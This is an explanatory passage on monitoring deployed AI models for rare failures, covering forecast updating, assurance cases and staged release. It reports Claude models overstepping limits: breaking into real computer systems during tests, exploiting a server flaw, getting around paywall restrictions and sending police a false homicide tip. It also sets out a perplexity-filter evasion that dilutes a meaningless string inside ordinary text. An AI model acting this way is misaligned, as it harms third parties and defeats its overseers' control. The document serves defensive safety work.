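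*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, detection took most of the 81 days, and Anthropic told the police less than three weeks after discovering the tip.

The order in which Anthropic searched probably added to the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a review of transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests and later expanded to other tests with possible internet access. The company looked for severe incidents first and lesser ones afterwards, which is sensible but means that a false tip may take a long time to find.

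Marking the tip as spam prevented harm, but it also meant that no detective followed up the tip and found it was false, which made an early report from outside less likely. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. The company judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact. As Rijo points out, it did not publish how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate how often Claude does such things. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until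 it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.

In September 2026, Anthropic gave more detailed figures for four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had given the tests internet access they should not have had. Anthropic found three of the incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. These came from tests that also had internet access.

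Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Those four incidents consisted of seven test runs, so about one flagged transcript in 1.3 million belonged to an incident. The scan looked for internet access rather than misbehaviour, so the rest were not all false alarms. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 380 years of full-time work to read them all.

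Finding all four incidents again is only weak evidence that the search missed little. A search with a 47% chance of detecting each incident, independently of the others, would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic could also search these records freely because they were its own, which providers often can't do with customers' conversations.

### Updating a forecast with live data

Forecasts of rare failures can be wrong when deployment queries differ from test queries. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can partly correct this mismatch but can't account for changes over time. Monitoring lets a developer keep correcting the forecast after release.

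A standard way to do this is to treat the original forecast as if it were a small amount of data. Suppose a developer forecasts two failures per million conversations and gives this forecast as much weight as two failures observed in one million conversations. In the first week, monitoring finds ten failures in a million conversations. The new estimate, in failures per million, is

(2 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 6

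A second week with the same result would raise the estimate to 22/3, or about 7.3, as the live data gradually outweigh the forecast. A developer who gave the original forecast only a tenth as much weight would already estimate about 9.3 after the first week.

The calculation so far assumes that monitoring catches every failure. If it catches only half, ten detected failures in a million conversations are equivalent to ten failures in half a million. The first week's estimate then becomes 12/1.5, or 8 per million.

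The developer cannot easily measure what share of failures the monitoring catches. They can review a random sample of unflagged conversations, but with failures this rare, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none shows only that the rate of missed failures is probably below 300 per million. Adding known attacks to the traffic as a test gives a more precise figure, but only for attacks that resemble the added ones.

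A large gap between the forecast and the live count is itself a warning. If the true rate were two per million, ten or more failures in a million conversations would occur in only about one week in 20,000. The developer should suspect that the forecast was wrong or that something has changed, such as a new technique spreading among users. If something has changed, averaging old and new data understates the current risk, so the older data should get less weight. The ten failures could also all come from one persistent user, which would make them much weaker evidence of a general change.

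Live queries can also improve the extrapolation from near misses. In the earlier illustration, the worst of 1,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the forecasts were 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. Suppose the developer then measures 10,000 real queries and finds that the worst has a probability of 2%. A line through the two measurements raises the forecast for 100,000 queries to about 19%, though a real forecast would need more than two points.

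### Assurance cases and defeaters

A newly discovered attack may undermine conclusions that a developer reached months earlier. An assurance case makes those conclusions easier to identify because it shows which narrower claims support the main safety claim and what evidence supports each one. A recorded objection to a claim is called a defeater, and until the developer answers it, that claim and every claim that depends on it are open again.

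Momcilovic and colleagues sketch an assurance case for a system that works with ordinary language. The main claim is that the system is robust to attacks. It depends partly on a claim that the system can withstand attacks generated by a program, which in turn depends on a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

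where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to token *i*. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The meaningless strings that some attack programs add to a request score much higher, so a filter can block them.

In the paper's example, the developer sets up a guardrail based on a best guess, records its errors as a defeater, and revises the strategy. In a hypothetical case of this kind, the developer blocks every message with a perplexity above 200, and tests on short messages support the claim that the filter stops meaningless strings. Monitoring then finds a successful attack that combined 50 meaningless tokens with 950 tokens of ordinary text. The ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and the meaningless string has a perplexity of 5,000, but the whole message scores only about 26 because the filter averages over all the tokens.

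The developer records this as a defeater, which reopens the claims about the filter and about program-generated attacks, as well as the main claim. The developer then changes the filter to score short stretches of text separately, and adds tests for long messages and for harmless messages that contain odd strings such as product codes. If the filter passes, the developer can restore a narrower version of the claim about it, that it stops meaningless strings above a certain length. The defeater stays on record with the evidence that resolved it.

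Other defeaters may remain unanswered. For example, an attack in fluent English has normal perplexity, so the claim that the system withstands such attacks needs support from another guardrail. A company that rents its model may also find that only the provider can fix a weakness, by retraining the model. Momcilovic and colleagues suggest that the company add restrictions in the meantime to give attackers fewer opportunities.

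They also propose storing the argument in a database so that software can evaluate it. When a guardrail fails, a developer could look up every claim that relies on it instead of rereading a long safety report. The approach should work best for tasks with clear tests. For example, a developer can run software tests on a program that a model has translated from Python to C, but no comparable test covers everything a model might write in English.

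Anthropic made a similar revision to its risk reports, although these aren't formal assurance cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company discovered the missing filters after publishing its February 2026 report, which hadn't considered the platforms where the chats took place. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. It still raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

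Momcilovic and colleagues present their cases as examples and don't test whether assurance cases reduce the number of incidents. Developers can add a defeater only after somebody has detected or thought of an attack, so an assurance case can't make up for poor monitoring.

### When one failure is too many

Monitoring can sometimes prevent a first failure, because filters can stop an attempt before it succeeds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for internal tests that detects when a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found that the cybersecurity classifiers it uses with Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins it had studied in depth. That was an easier test than catching a new kind of failure,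 since the company already knew what had happened.

When a failure can occur many times, stopping it quickly prevents most of the harm. If an attack succeeds ten times a day, stopping it after two days limits the total to 20 successes, while stopping it after 81 days allows 810. If the daily number doubled every week as the technique spread, the total after 81 days would exceed 300,000.

Developers can also limit the harm from the first failure by releasing a model gradually. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 conversations on average, and the first 1% of users have 100,000 conversations with it. There is a 63% chance of at least one failure before the other 99% get access. The developer still has to notice the failure, and attackers may not be among the early users.

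The objection is much stronger when a single failure could cause large-scale, irreversible harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Learning from the first case is then unacceptable. The developer needs protection that doesn't depend on having seen the attack before, such as strict limits on what the system can do, and may have to withhold the model. The objection also applies to models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers or force their owners to install a new guardrail.

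But testing before release often depends on earlier failures too. Anthropic did not anticipate the four break-ins in its tests because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one to its tests for new models, and it thinks other gaps probably remain.
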